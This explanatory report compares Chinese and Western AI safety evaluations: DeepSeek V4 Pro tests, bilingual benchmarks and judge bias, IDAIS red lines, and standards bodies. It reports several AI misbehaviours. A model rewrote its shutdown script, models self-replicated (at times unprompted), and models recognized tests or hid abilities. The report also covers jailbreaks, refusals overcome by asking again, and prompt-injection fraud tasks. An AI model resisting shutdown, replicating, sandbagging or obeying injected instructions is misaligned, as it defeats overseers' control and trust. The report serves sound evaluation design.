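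### DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in China and abroad

Concordia AI tested the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, tested the earlier one.

| | Concordia AI, November 2026 | CAISI, May 2026 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API | Weights on its own servers | Weights, not hosted by DeepSeek |
| Risk domains | Cyber, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | Cyber, beside general abilities | Cyber |
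| Hacking | Helped find and exploit flaws; could not complete an attack on a live target | About 32% of hard challenges | Similar to Opus 4.5 on short tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated network |
| Position | Below the best open and closed models in all five domains | About 8 months behind overall | 5 months behind on short tasks, more on the network |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks cut safety scores by about 40–65 points | Not covered | Occasional refusals, overcome by asking again |
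| Shutdown | Rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails | Not covered | Not covered |

Concordia AI and UK AISI reached similar conclusions about hacking. Each found that the model it tested is useful for separate steps of an attack but has trouble carrying out a long one. The estimates of five and eight months differ mainly because UK AISI measured only cyber skills, while CAISI's figure also covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning, and gives each domain equal weight.

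The safeguard results are harder to reconcile. Concordia AI measured how far jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores, while UK AISI gave the model hacking tasks and recorded when it refused. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the technical tasks, so two testers could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

Only Concordia AI, of the three, has a result on loss of control. A Western government that wants to know how V4 Pro reacts to being shut down has to start with the Chinese assessment or run its own, less artificial test on the weights.

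The change of model version is the easiest to account for, because Concordia AI also tested the August model's predecessor. If CAISI and UK AISI used that version, its scores would show how much of the difference in results comes from the model and how much from the tests.

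## Comparing results across Chinese and English

China's content tests use Chinese prompts, while most hacking and biology benchmarks are in English, including many that Chinese evaluators use. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 84% in Chinese, the gap could come from weaker safeguards in Chinese, the translation, local law or the software that grades the answers.

Chinese and English results are easiest to compare on tests that a program can score. In a hacking challenge, the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, whatever language the instructions are in. Refusal rates and propensity tests are harder to compare because a person or another model has to read each answer and decide whether it is harmful.

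### Why the same test can give different results

A translation can make a request sound more or less harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to "forge" handwriting that became "copy" in Malay. A model that helps with the Malay version hasn't failed the English test. Translations into Chinese can be good, at least for ordinary prompts. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 machine-translated Chinese prompts at 4.32 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.78 for fidelity.

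Disguised requests are harder to translate. Chinese users can hide a forbidden word by spelling it in Latin letters or splitting a character into its parts. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) uses both tricks, among others, in its test prompts. English has no exact equivalent of a split character, so a test translated from English leaves such tricks out.

Safety training also covers some languages better than others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo-32B gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of prompts in Chinese and 25.8% of the same prompts in Albanian. Across eight open models, the Chinese rate ranged from 0 to 9.8%. But such a gap can reflect a model's ability in each language instead of its safety training. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small Llama model that reproduced English song lyrics on request but not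 Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all.

Local law can change whether a request is harmful. Canadian testers who worked on the Cantonese part of Vij and colleagues' study pointed out that the copyright on T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" had expired in Canada, so asking for the poem no longer tested for piracy there. *All Languages Matter* (2023) started from a Chinese benchmark and removed the items tied to Chinese culture, while *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 harm subcategories specific to each country. Removing local items makes scores easier to compare but misses local harms. Whether to remove them matters less for severe hazards, since helping someone make a nerve agent is a crime in both China and the West. Chinese-language data can also come from outside mainland China. The data in *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) come from Taiwan, which has its own laws and uses traditional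 characters.

The last cause is the judge, a second language model that grades the answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on tasks in 25 languages. The judges' verdicts agreed across languages at only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly fixed this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were less reliable on bad financial advice than on open violence. The language and style of the text also affected their consistency.

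Some evidence suggests that judge bias can be small. *Who Pays More for Safety?* translated all the answers back into English and graded them again. Its measure of the downside of safety training in each language changed by at most 0.07, and by almost nothing on average. But the individual verdicts correlated at only about 0.8, so a judge that is right on average can still be unreliable on a single answer.

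### What the Chinese-language benchmarks cover

Most Chinese-language safety benchmarks test whether models follow content rules. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) took its categories from TC260's basic requirements, which are also the source of China's mandatory content test. *ChineseSafe* (2024) has 205,034 examples chosen to match content moderation on the Chinese internet. By 2025, models had become good at refusing plainly worded requests, and *JailBench* (2025) argued that the prompts in existing Chinese tests were no longer harmful enough to expose deeper weaknesses.

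Results for C-SafeQA, a newer benchmark, support that argument. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, divided an internal safety policy into 269 risks and wrote a question and a statement for each. They disguised these 538 prompts in 21 ways, which produced 8,877 more. Four Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, answered all the prompts. Several models labeled the answers, and three experts checked samples without seeing those labels. The Chinese models gave unsafe answers to about 1–3% of the plain prompts but 12–30% of the disguised ones.

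Yang and colleagues also graded seven automatic judges against their own labels. No judge was best at both catching unsafe answers and not flagging safe ones, and all seven missed more unsafe answers when the prompt used an acrostic. The published data include the prompts, answers and verdicts, but not the full safety policy. A foreign evaluator can therefore recalculate the scores but can't fully check how the policy separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

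*CSSBench* (2026) tests small models on similar Chinese disguises and also checks whether they refuse harmless questions. The main Chinese benchmark for severe hazards is ForesightSafety Bench. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models with it and found that nearly all did well on ordinary content but much worse on risky autonomy, scientific hazards and existential risks. In the rankings, which cover behavior rather than dangerous capability, Anthropic's Claude models were safest, followed by or level with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's.

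The table also includes CNSafe. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in matching Chinese and English versions.

| Benchmark | Compiled by | Size | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SafeQA | Yang and colleagues | 9,415 prompts | Content rules |
| ChiSafe-PAS | Zaghouani and colleagues | 1,897 prompts | Self-harm and violence, drugs and illicit trade, fraud, satire |
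| ForesightSafety Bench | Tong and colleagues | Tens of thousands of data points | Severe hazards, content, risks in particular industries |
| CNSafe | Ying and colleagues | 3,100 cases | Content rules and discrimination |

### Matched prompts in Chinese and English

Ying and colleagues ran CNSafe on two DeepSeek models, using GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as judges, and had people check a sample. R1 gave unsafe answers to 22% of the Chinese prompts and 62% of the English ones, averaged over the four categories they scored. V3's rates were 9% and 13%. They report an overall gap of 21.7 points, which comes almost entirely from R1. They also state that results were worse in English in every category, but V3 did slightly worse in Chinese on commercial misconduct (12.4% against 11.2%).

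A likely explanation for R1's gap is that DeepSeek had to satisfy China's content rules in Chinese and did less to teach the model those rules in English. Without a full human check in both languages, though, some of the gap could come from the judges.

Other tests give smaller gaps, in both directions:

- In *SafetyBench* (2023), a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B scored 78.2 in Chinese and 73.9 in English. GPT-3.5 scored 77.4 in Chinese and 80.3 in English, and GPT-4 scored 89.0 in both.
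- In *S-Eval* (2024), the Chinese model ErnieBot-4.0 had a safety score of 79.7% in Chinese and 87.6% in English.
- In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's safety score was 0.49 in English and 0.52 across four languages, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The four-language score includes the English prompts, so the real difference between English and the other languages is about a third larger. It also doesn't give a separate figure for each language.
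- With the forced-choice prompts in *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), open models tended to do worse in English and proprietary models worse in Chinese.

I don't see a fixed correction that would turn a Chinese score into an English one.

The size and direction of the gap between Chinese and English results depend on the model and the test. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points much more often in Chinese than in English. For misuse, the worse of the two scores matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the language.

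### The joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU but not China. For Vij and colleagues' study, institutes from nine of these members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

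Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. In Mandarin, both models did worse than in English, and several kinds of jailbreak succeeded more than half the time. One prompt involved revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid. Both models objected to the revenge but overlooked the drug dealing.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. Across languages, they disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers. But over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers rather than from grading.

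The network's next exercise tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report these pass rates, as graded by people:

| Situation | Model A, English | Model A, Mandarin | Model B, English | Model B, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for help with fraud | 56% | 38% | 44% | 28% |
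| User asks for private information | 34% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| Hidden instruction to commit fraud | 31% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Hidden instruction to leak information | 84% | 56% | 4% | 20% |
| Ordinary task with a risk of leaks | 72% | 68% | 12% | 48% |

Model A was consistently safer in English, but Model B often did better in Mandarin. Model B's 12% pass rate on ordinary tasks in English came mainly from failures to use the tools properly, so the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. The samples were also very small. The hidden fraud instructions apparently came from a set of 13 tasks, which would make Model A's drop from 31% to 8% a difference of three tasks in a single run.

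The judges did far worse in Mandarin than in English. One disagreed with people on 34% of the fraud tasks and 52% of the leak tasks, compared with 12% and 20% in English. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people, although judges were more lenient in most other languages. Relying on them alone would have made the models look less safe in Mandarin than people found them.

Both studies recommend adapting names, places and cultural references instead of translating literally. Vij and colleagues had told their translators to leave proper names unchanged, then found that English names in translated prompts made the tests less effective. Tests of agents also need consistent translations of the task and its tools. In one Mandarin task that called for Chinese names, the agents planned in Chinese but gave the tools English values, and completed only part of the task. The studies also call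 for human review of translations, repeated runs, and graders who don't see the judge's verdict while grading.

In July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, added advice to check judges against human grades on a representative sample, consider using several judges, and report the uncertainty. The guide doesn't cover refusal or propensity tests, where a judge's language bias matters most.

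### How judge error alone can create a gap

Suppose a tester sends a model 500 harmful prompts in English and the same 500 in Chinese. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model really refuses the same 450 prompts in both languages, but the judge makes more mistakes in Chinese:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals | 450 | 450 |
| Refusals the judge missed | 5 | 36 |
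| Harmful answers the judge counted as refusals | 5 | 6 |
| Reported refusals | 450 (90%) | 420 (84%) |

To find the confidence interval for the six-point difference, the tester counts the prompts on which the two verdicts differ. Say the judge recorded a refusal only in English for *b* = 41 prompts and only in Chinese for *c* = 11. With *n* = 500 prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

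or 6 ± 2.8 points. The interval runs from 3.2 to 8.8 points and excludes zero, so the tester would report a statistically significant weakness in Chinese that doesn't exist. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The judge's error rate in Chinese here is 8.4%, lower than the 10.6% disagreement that Vij and colleagues found in Mandarin.

Human grades can correct this. The tester has people grade a random sample of the Chinese answers, subtracts the judge's refusal rate on that sample from theirs, and adds the difference to the judge's rate for the full set. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the methods in the network's guide. But with a sample of 100, the correction alone would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points, nearly as large as the gap. With only 500 answers per language, people should grade all of them.

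### A bilingual test both sides could trust

Chinese and Western evaluators could run a joint test as follows:

1. Choose requests that are clearly harmful under both legal systems, such as help with a chemical weapon or an attack on a hospital network. Each side can test its own content rules separately.
2. Have each side write half the prompts in its own language. Translators adapt them for the other language, and native speakers from both sides remove any pair that differs in meaning or severity. Disguises that work in only one language get a separate score.
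3. Add harmless tasks of similar difficulty in both languages, to show whether a model is refusing or just can't do the work.
4. Run the same version of the model with the same settings several times, and tell it which language to answer in.
5. Agree on written grading rules before anyone sees the results, including what to do with an answer that gives a warning and then helps. Bilingual graders from both sides then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided.
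6. Use an automatic judge for larger sets only after measuring its errors in each language, and correct its scores with enough human grades to keep the margin smaller than the gap in question.
7. Publish the result for each language and risk domain, with the paired difference, its confidence interval and the rate at which the graders disagreed. Both sides keep the full answers, so that either can grade them again.

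## Turning agreed red lines into test criteria

Chinese and Western scientists have signed several joint statements on what AI systems must never do, but none contains a test. To judge whether a model has crossed a red line, evaluators must first interpret the wording, and their interpretations can differ. In December 2024, researchers at a Chinese university declared that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication, but four months later the British government's testers found no credible threat.

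### What the signatories agreed

The most specific list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists that began in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps, which also rules out building a new system of similar or greater ability
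- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines

These red lines require different kinds of test. Copying and cyberattacks need capability tests, and power seeking needs a propensity test. For weapons, testers have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

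The later texts cover testing in more detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed by scientists in Venice, proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, because the signatories thought tests gave too coarse a picture.

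Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, reported that the Shanghai statement of July 2025 shifted the focus from marking out risks to keeping advanced AI under human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* also noted a change of tone. Earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

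The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed two months later, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it. It urges governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, but leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

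The table draws partly on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all five texts.

| Text | Other signatories | On testing and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | The head of Zhipu (now Z.ai); ByteDance's head of research | Developers must show that their models will not cross a line |
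| Venice, September 2024 | Zhipu's chief scientist; a researcher at Anthropic | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, independent audits before release |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | The director of CAICT's AI institute; researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Anthropic | Verifiable red lines for behavior; an international body to coordinate standards |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Z.ai; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; OpenAI's chief scientist | Verifiable lines with robust enforcement |
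| London, April 2026 | Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University | Cyber thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where needed, a delay |

These signatures do not bind any government, but they matter for testing because some signatories work at the organizations that would have to build or undergo the tests.

Some proposed red lines can't be turned into model tests. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's website, separates unacceptable behavior by AI systems from unacceptable uses of them. One of the Global Call's examples of an unacceptable use is giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. An inspector would have to examine a country's command system to check for this, because testing the model wouldn't show whether it had been given that authority.

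It is also easier to agree on risk areas than on specific red lines. At an expert workshop in Athens, participants' proposals fell into seven domains, including loss of control, CBRN and cyber offense. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) states that the specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

### From a sentence to a test

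Turning a red line into a test takes six decisions. The Beijing line on cyberattacks shows what they involve:

1. The threat scenario settles who causes the harm and to whom. It might be a criminal who runs a downloaded model against a mid-sized company. Governments have to agree on this, and on how much money counts as a "serious" loss.
2. The required ability follows from the scenario. Here, the model has to get from a first foothold to the company's most valuable data without human help. Security specialists from both sides could settle this.
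3. The task stands in for the real attack. Evaluators have to choose a simulated network, decide whether it has active defenders, and agree on the model's tools and time limit.
4. The measure could be the average number of steps completed, the share of attempts that succeed, or whether any attempt succeeds. Evaluators should choose it before they see results.
5. The threshold is the score that counts as a crossing. Governments and developers both have to accept it, since it affects which models a company can release.
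6. The consequence might be a second test, stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Someone with legal authority has to be able to impose it.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in the British-American test in one of ten attempts. Whether that result crosses the threshold depends on steps 3 to 5. If one success is enough, K3 was over the threshold in July 2026. If the threshold is half of all attempts, K3 was far below it. If the scenario must include active defenders, the test can't show whether K3 crossed the threshold, because the simulated network had none.

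Scientists can make many of these decisions without their governments. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that they can work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing model weights. But Dong doesn't expect verification to remove all the politics, and most of it would remain in steps 1, 5 and 6.

The signatories have revised the consequence of crossing a red line more than any other step. At their first meeting, in 2023, they wanted any system that crossed one shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model after release. In London, they instead asked governments and developers to set cyber thresholds together and write them into a legal compact, so that a high score would delay release while the weights are still private.

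Another option is a duty to report incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a shared definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. The definition covers events such as the theft of model weights or an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm. To be useful for red lines, the definition would also have to cover test results, which ideally come before any harm.

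### What it takes to show that a line is safe

The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which is much harder to meet than it sounds. One successful run can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failed runs proves that it doesn't. If a model crosses the line in none of *n* independent runs, the highest crossing rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

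p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 26%, and 300 clean runs with a rate of up to 1%. To show that a model crosses the line in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, whereas an attacker will search for a prompt that works rather than pick prompts at random.

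The OECD commentary concedes that developers of current language models probably can't prove compliance. It argues that they should redesign their systems so that they can, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to show an extremely low chance of failure before starting it. This position is consistent, but it would turn a red line into a ban on most current models. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to agree to that while both treat AI as a race or a first priority. The Venice approach of demanding more evidence as abilities grow has a better chance of being accepted.

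### Self-replication: one red line, several verdicts

Evaluators have measured at least three different things as self-replication, although it should be one of the easier red lines to test. According to the OECD commentary, it should be easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

The best-known claim comes from Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to agent software and told them to replicate themselves. A trial succeeded if, without human help, it ended with a separate, working copy running on the same machine. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In a larger study in March 2025, the Fudan group found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including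 some small enough to run on a personal computer. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement.

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) started from a more demanding threat, a model that spreads across the internet and keeps itself running. It divided this into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the weights out, installing it on new machines, and keeping it running there. UK AISI wrote 20 families of tasks and tried them on five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. UK AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat.

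Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would replicate without being told to. According to AI Safety in China, one scenario suddenly increased the agent's workload and the other cut its operating resources. The researchers followed each agent through four stages: recognizing that the situation called for action, forming an intention to replicate, making the copy, and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication".

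| | Fudan University | UK AISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model copy itself when told to? | Could it spread and survive on its own? | Does it copy itself without being told to? |
| Type of test | Capability, whole task | Capability, separate parts | Propensity |
| Models | 2, then 32 | 5 | 21 |
| Main result | 50% and 90% of trials; later 11 of 32 systems | Best model passed 15 of 20 task families | Over half showed the tendency |
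| Verdict | Red line crossed | No credible threat yet | Many models at risk of uncontrolled replication |

The percentages in these studies measure different things. UK AISI's pass mark for a task family is roughly an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which a model reaches if it succeeds in about 7% of single attempts. Llama succeeded in 50% of single trials, which would give it a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten. The Fudan models would therefore do very well by UK AISI's more generous measure, but their task was much easier.

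UK AISI's separate scores have the opposite problem, because they can make the whole task look easier than it is. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities, and the chances were independent, it would complete the full sequence only 13% of the time.

The literal wording of the Beijing sentence supports Fudan, because the models could make a copy without human assistance, although the researchers had approved the copying by asking for it. But the signatories wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and a copy that its owner can delete from the same computer does little to bring one about. UK AISI's criterion tests for something closer to that danger. The Shanghai study measured something the other two did not, but its result is hard to interpret because a sensible system administrator might also start another copy during a rush of work. The result counts as crossing the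 red line only if the agent's instructions clearly didn't allow copying.

The two sides could accept all these findings by giving them different places on one scale:

- A first warning, when a model can make a working copy on a test machine after someone tells it to. The Fudan models reached this level.
- A second warning, when it can install a copy on a machine it has no permission to use and keep it running while someone tries to remove it.
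- The red line, when it can do all this and sometimes does so against its instructions.

This would fit the Venice thresholds and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. The Chinese and British testers would need to agree on the second task, including how hard the defenders try. Governments would need to decide what action each warning triggers.

They would also have to repeat the tests often. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Its April 2025 conclusion is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

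### Power seeking and deception

Power seeking is difficult to test because useful agents also acquire things. The OECD commentary suggests defining it as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in the future. That definition is too broad, since an agent that installs a large software package at its user's request would qualify.

Adding permission to the definition makes it easier to test. An evaluator could give an office agent a task it can finish with the access it has, leave an administrator's password in a file it can read, and count how often the agent uses the password. TC260's latest framework already describes models that take system permissions without authorization, so Chinese evaluators should recognize the problem. But the test would miss an agent that gains influence by persuading people, which leaves a less clear record.

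Deception is even harder to test for, because a model that crosses the Beijing line on deception misleads its evaluators about the other four lines and may well pass the tests for those too. This isn't a remote worry, since some Chinese and American models already recognize when they are being tested.

With open weights, a tester can retrain the model briefly on a few correct answers and repeat the test. A sudden jump in the score suggests that the model was holding back, although the retraining may also have taught it something. Evaluators can test themselves as well. One team trains some models to hide an ability, and a second team tries to identify those models. If a Chinese team and a Western team took turns in each role, both would learn how far to trust a test that finds nothing hidden. Because the exercise measures the evaluators' skill, it can't certify that any particular model isn't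 hiding an ability.

### Gaming and false alarms

A developer that knows the threshold can aim just below it. If the threshold is success in half of all attempts, the developer can give the model poor tools, stop at 45% and report a pass. It can also train the model to fail the specific tasks. This is gaming only if the score falls while the dangerous ability remains, because the purpose of a red line is to get such abilities removed.

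Keeping the threshold secret, as the US government does for its cyber tests, would make the tests harder to game, but it would also prevent countries from agreeing on a shared red line. It is better to publish the criterion and the consequence of meeting it, and keep the test tasks private. An outside tester should also choose the tools and try to restore any suppressed ability by retraining the model. The Venice signatories asked for independent auditors with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. This access would make a deliberately weak test easier to spot.

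The opposite danger is premature alarm. After Fudan's announcement, people could still download Llama and Qwen, and no government treated the result as an emergency. If evaluators keep announcing crossed red lines and nothing happens, officials will learn to ignore them. Evaluators could instead call such a result an early warning, and wait for a laboratory in another country to reproduce it before anyone declares a red line crossed.

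Waiting for certainty also has risks, and for open-weight models they are greater than those of a false alarm. A false alarm before release means a second test and perhaps a few weeks' delay for the developer, while a missed red-line crossing can't be corrected once the weights are public. The first warning should therefore come early and have mild consequences, and release should be paused only if a second laboratory confirms the result.

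## Taking safety tests into international standards bodies

If a Chinese and a British laboratory agree on a test, the agreement binds only those two. An international standard gives regulators, customers and other laboratories a common text to cite. More than 100 Chinese experts take part in the main international committee on AI standards, so China could introduce tests there. But most of the projects they lead concern data, performance and computing, and none of the committee's testing projects described below is about dangerous capabilities.

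### From proposal to standard

Two standards organizations, ISO and IEC, jointly run a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American body, ANSI, holds the secretariat, according to ISO. China takes part through a domestic "mirror" committee, whose secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI).

The rulebook in force since October 2026, ISO/IEC (2026), takes a full standard through these stages:

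1. **Preliminary (optional):** the committee studies an idea for up to 24 months.
2. **Proposal:** a national body, or another body with the right to do so, submits at least an outline. Members vote for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five countries must promise experts.
3. **Preparatory:** a working group of experts writes the draft.
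4. **Committee:** countries comment for at least eight weeks, and the group revises the text until the chair finds consensus. The chair can skip this stage.
5. **Enquiry:** national bodies vote for 12 weeks.
6. **Approval:** they vote on the final text for six weeks.
7. **Publication:** ISO and IEC publish within another six weeks.

A draft passes the enquiry vote if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if only 32 participating members vote, nine votes against stop the draft, even though the 23 in favor are more than two-thirds. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

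China has one vote, however many experts it sends, so it can't pass or block a standard alone. Its experts have more influence in the working groups, where they can write the first draft and decide what the others debate.

The ballots and comment periods take 38 weeks, not counting drafting. A technical specification, which covers subjects still under development, needs only the proposal vote and one eight-week ballot, which together take 20 weeks. Most of SC 42's testing projects are technical specifications.

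### Moving a standard between China and ISO

China can also offer a standard it has already written. Since October 2026, a single adoption process has replaced the old fast-track procedure (ISO, 2026). Any participating country can propose an existing document if its publisher agrees. Members vote for four weeks on whether to start and then hold the usual 12-week enquiry vote.

This route is fast, but other countries can't improve the text along the way. If their comments call for immediate changes, either the adoption ends or the document goes through the ordinary stages. The route suits a test that laboratories in several countries already use, but it would work badly for China's content test, which other countries would want to rewrite.

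In the other direction, every member may republish an international standard as its own. China's general risk management standard, for example, is identical to ISO 31000. Its standard on managing AI risks, GB/T 46347-2025, is based more loosely on ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe has also adopted, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Chinese and European companies can therefore use much of the same risk management process.

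But GB/T 46347 grades how well an organization manages risk, and the main risks it covers are discrimination, biased data, privacy, deepfakes and information bubbles. A company could get a top grade without finding out whether its model can break into a network.

### What Chinese experts work on in SC 42

Chinese experts chair SC 42's working groups on data and on computational approaches. By December 2025 they had led six published documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Only two of the eleven mainly concern risk or control: a specification on the controllability of automated systems, and guidance on the risks of generative AI. The others cover subjects such as data quality, computing devices and training efficiency. NISO's *New and Emerging Specs Standards July 2026* (2026) lists the guidance on training efficiency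 as published.

Countries other than China lead the projects closest to safety testing. Singapore proposed the specification for testing generative AI, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO says the specification covers quality assessment, "which encompasses safety", and that its methods include red teaming. A separate specification will give guidance on red teaming any kind of AI technology. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a listing by the Serbian standards institute, shows that it covers terms, attack vectors and ways to plan and run an assessment.

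A more ambitious proposal, for a full standard on evaluating large language models, has made less progress. Its ballot closed in December 2025, according to ISS's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025). By late January, ISS had listed it as a preliminary item, which suggests it didn't win enough support.

| Project | Subject | Led by China? | Latest known status | Use for dangerous capability tests |
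|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Yes | Published 2024 | Background for loss of control |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Yes | In development, December 2025 | Guidance on risks |
| 4213, new edition | Performance in classification and similar tasks | Yes | In development, December 2025 | None |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | No | Published November 2025 | General test planning |
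| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | No | Registered April 2025 | Method could apply |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality of text generators, including safety | No (Singapore) | Registered, with a working draft, mid-2026 | Method could apply |
| 26200 | Evaluation of large language models | Proposer unclear | Preliminary, January 2026 | Too early to judge |

A laboratory could follow the red teaming guidance when it tests whether a model helps with a cyberattack. But the laboratory would still choose the tasks and the threshold itself, and Chinese and Western testers differ most on those choices.

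### The ITU and IEEE

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and nearly every government belongs to it. Its standards director, Seizo Onoe, wrote in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) that "every step forward is determined by consensus decision".

At the ITU's July 2026 summit, CAICT, which tests coding models in China, launched an initiative asking organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A workshop at the summit also continued an ITU study group's benchmarking work. CAICT could make the initiative useful for assessing dangerous capabilities by contributing its coding tests and naming the models it evaluated.

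IEEE, an engineers' association, lets individuals and companies take part directly, so Chinese and American developers could write a test together without a vote between countries. It also co-publishes the software testing standards that TS 42119-2 applies to AI (ISO, 2025). A researcher at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, chaired the IEEE group that wrote its 2020 guide to federated learning, a way of training models without pooling the data. That guide covers data and privacy, so it is a precedent for Chinese leadership at IEEE but not for a dangerous capability test.

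### The standards China is writing at home

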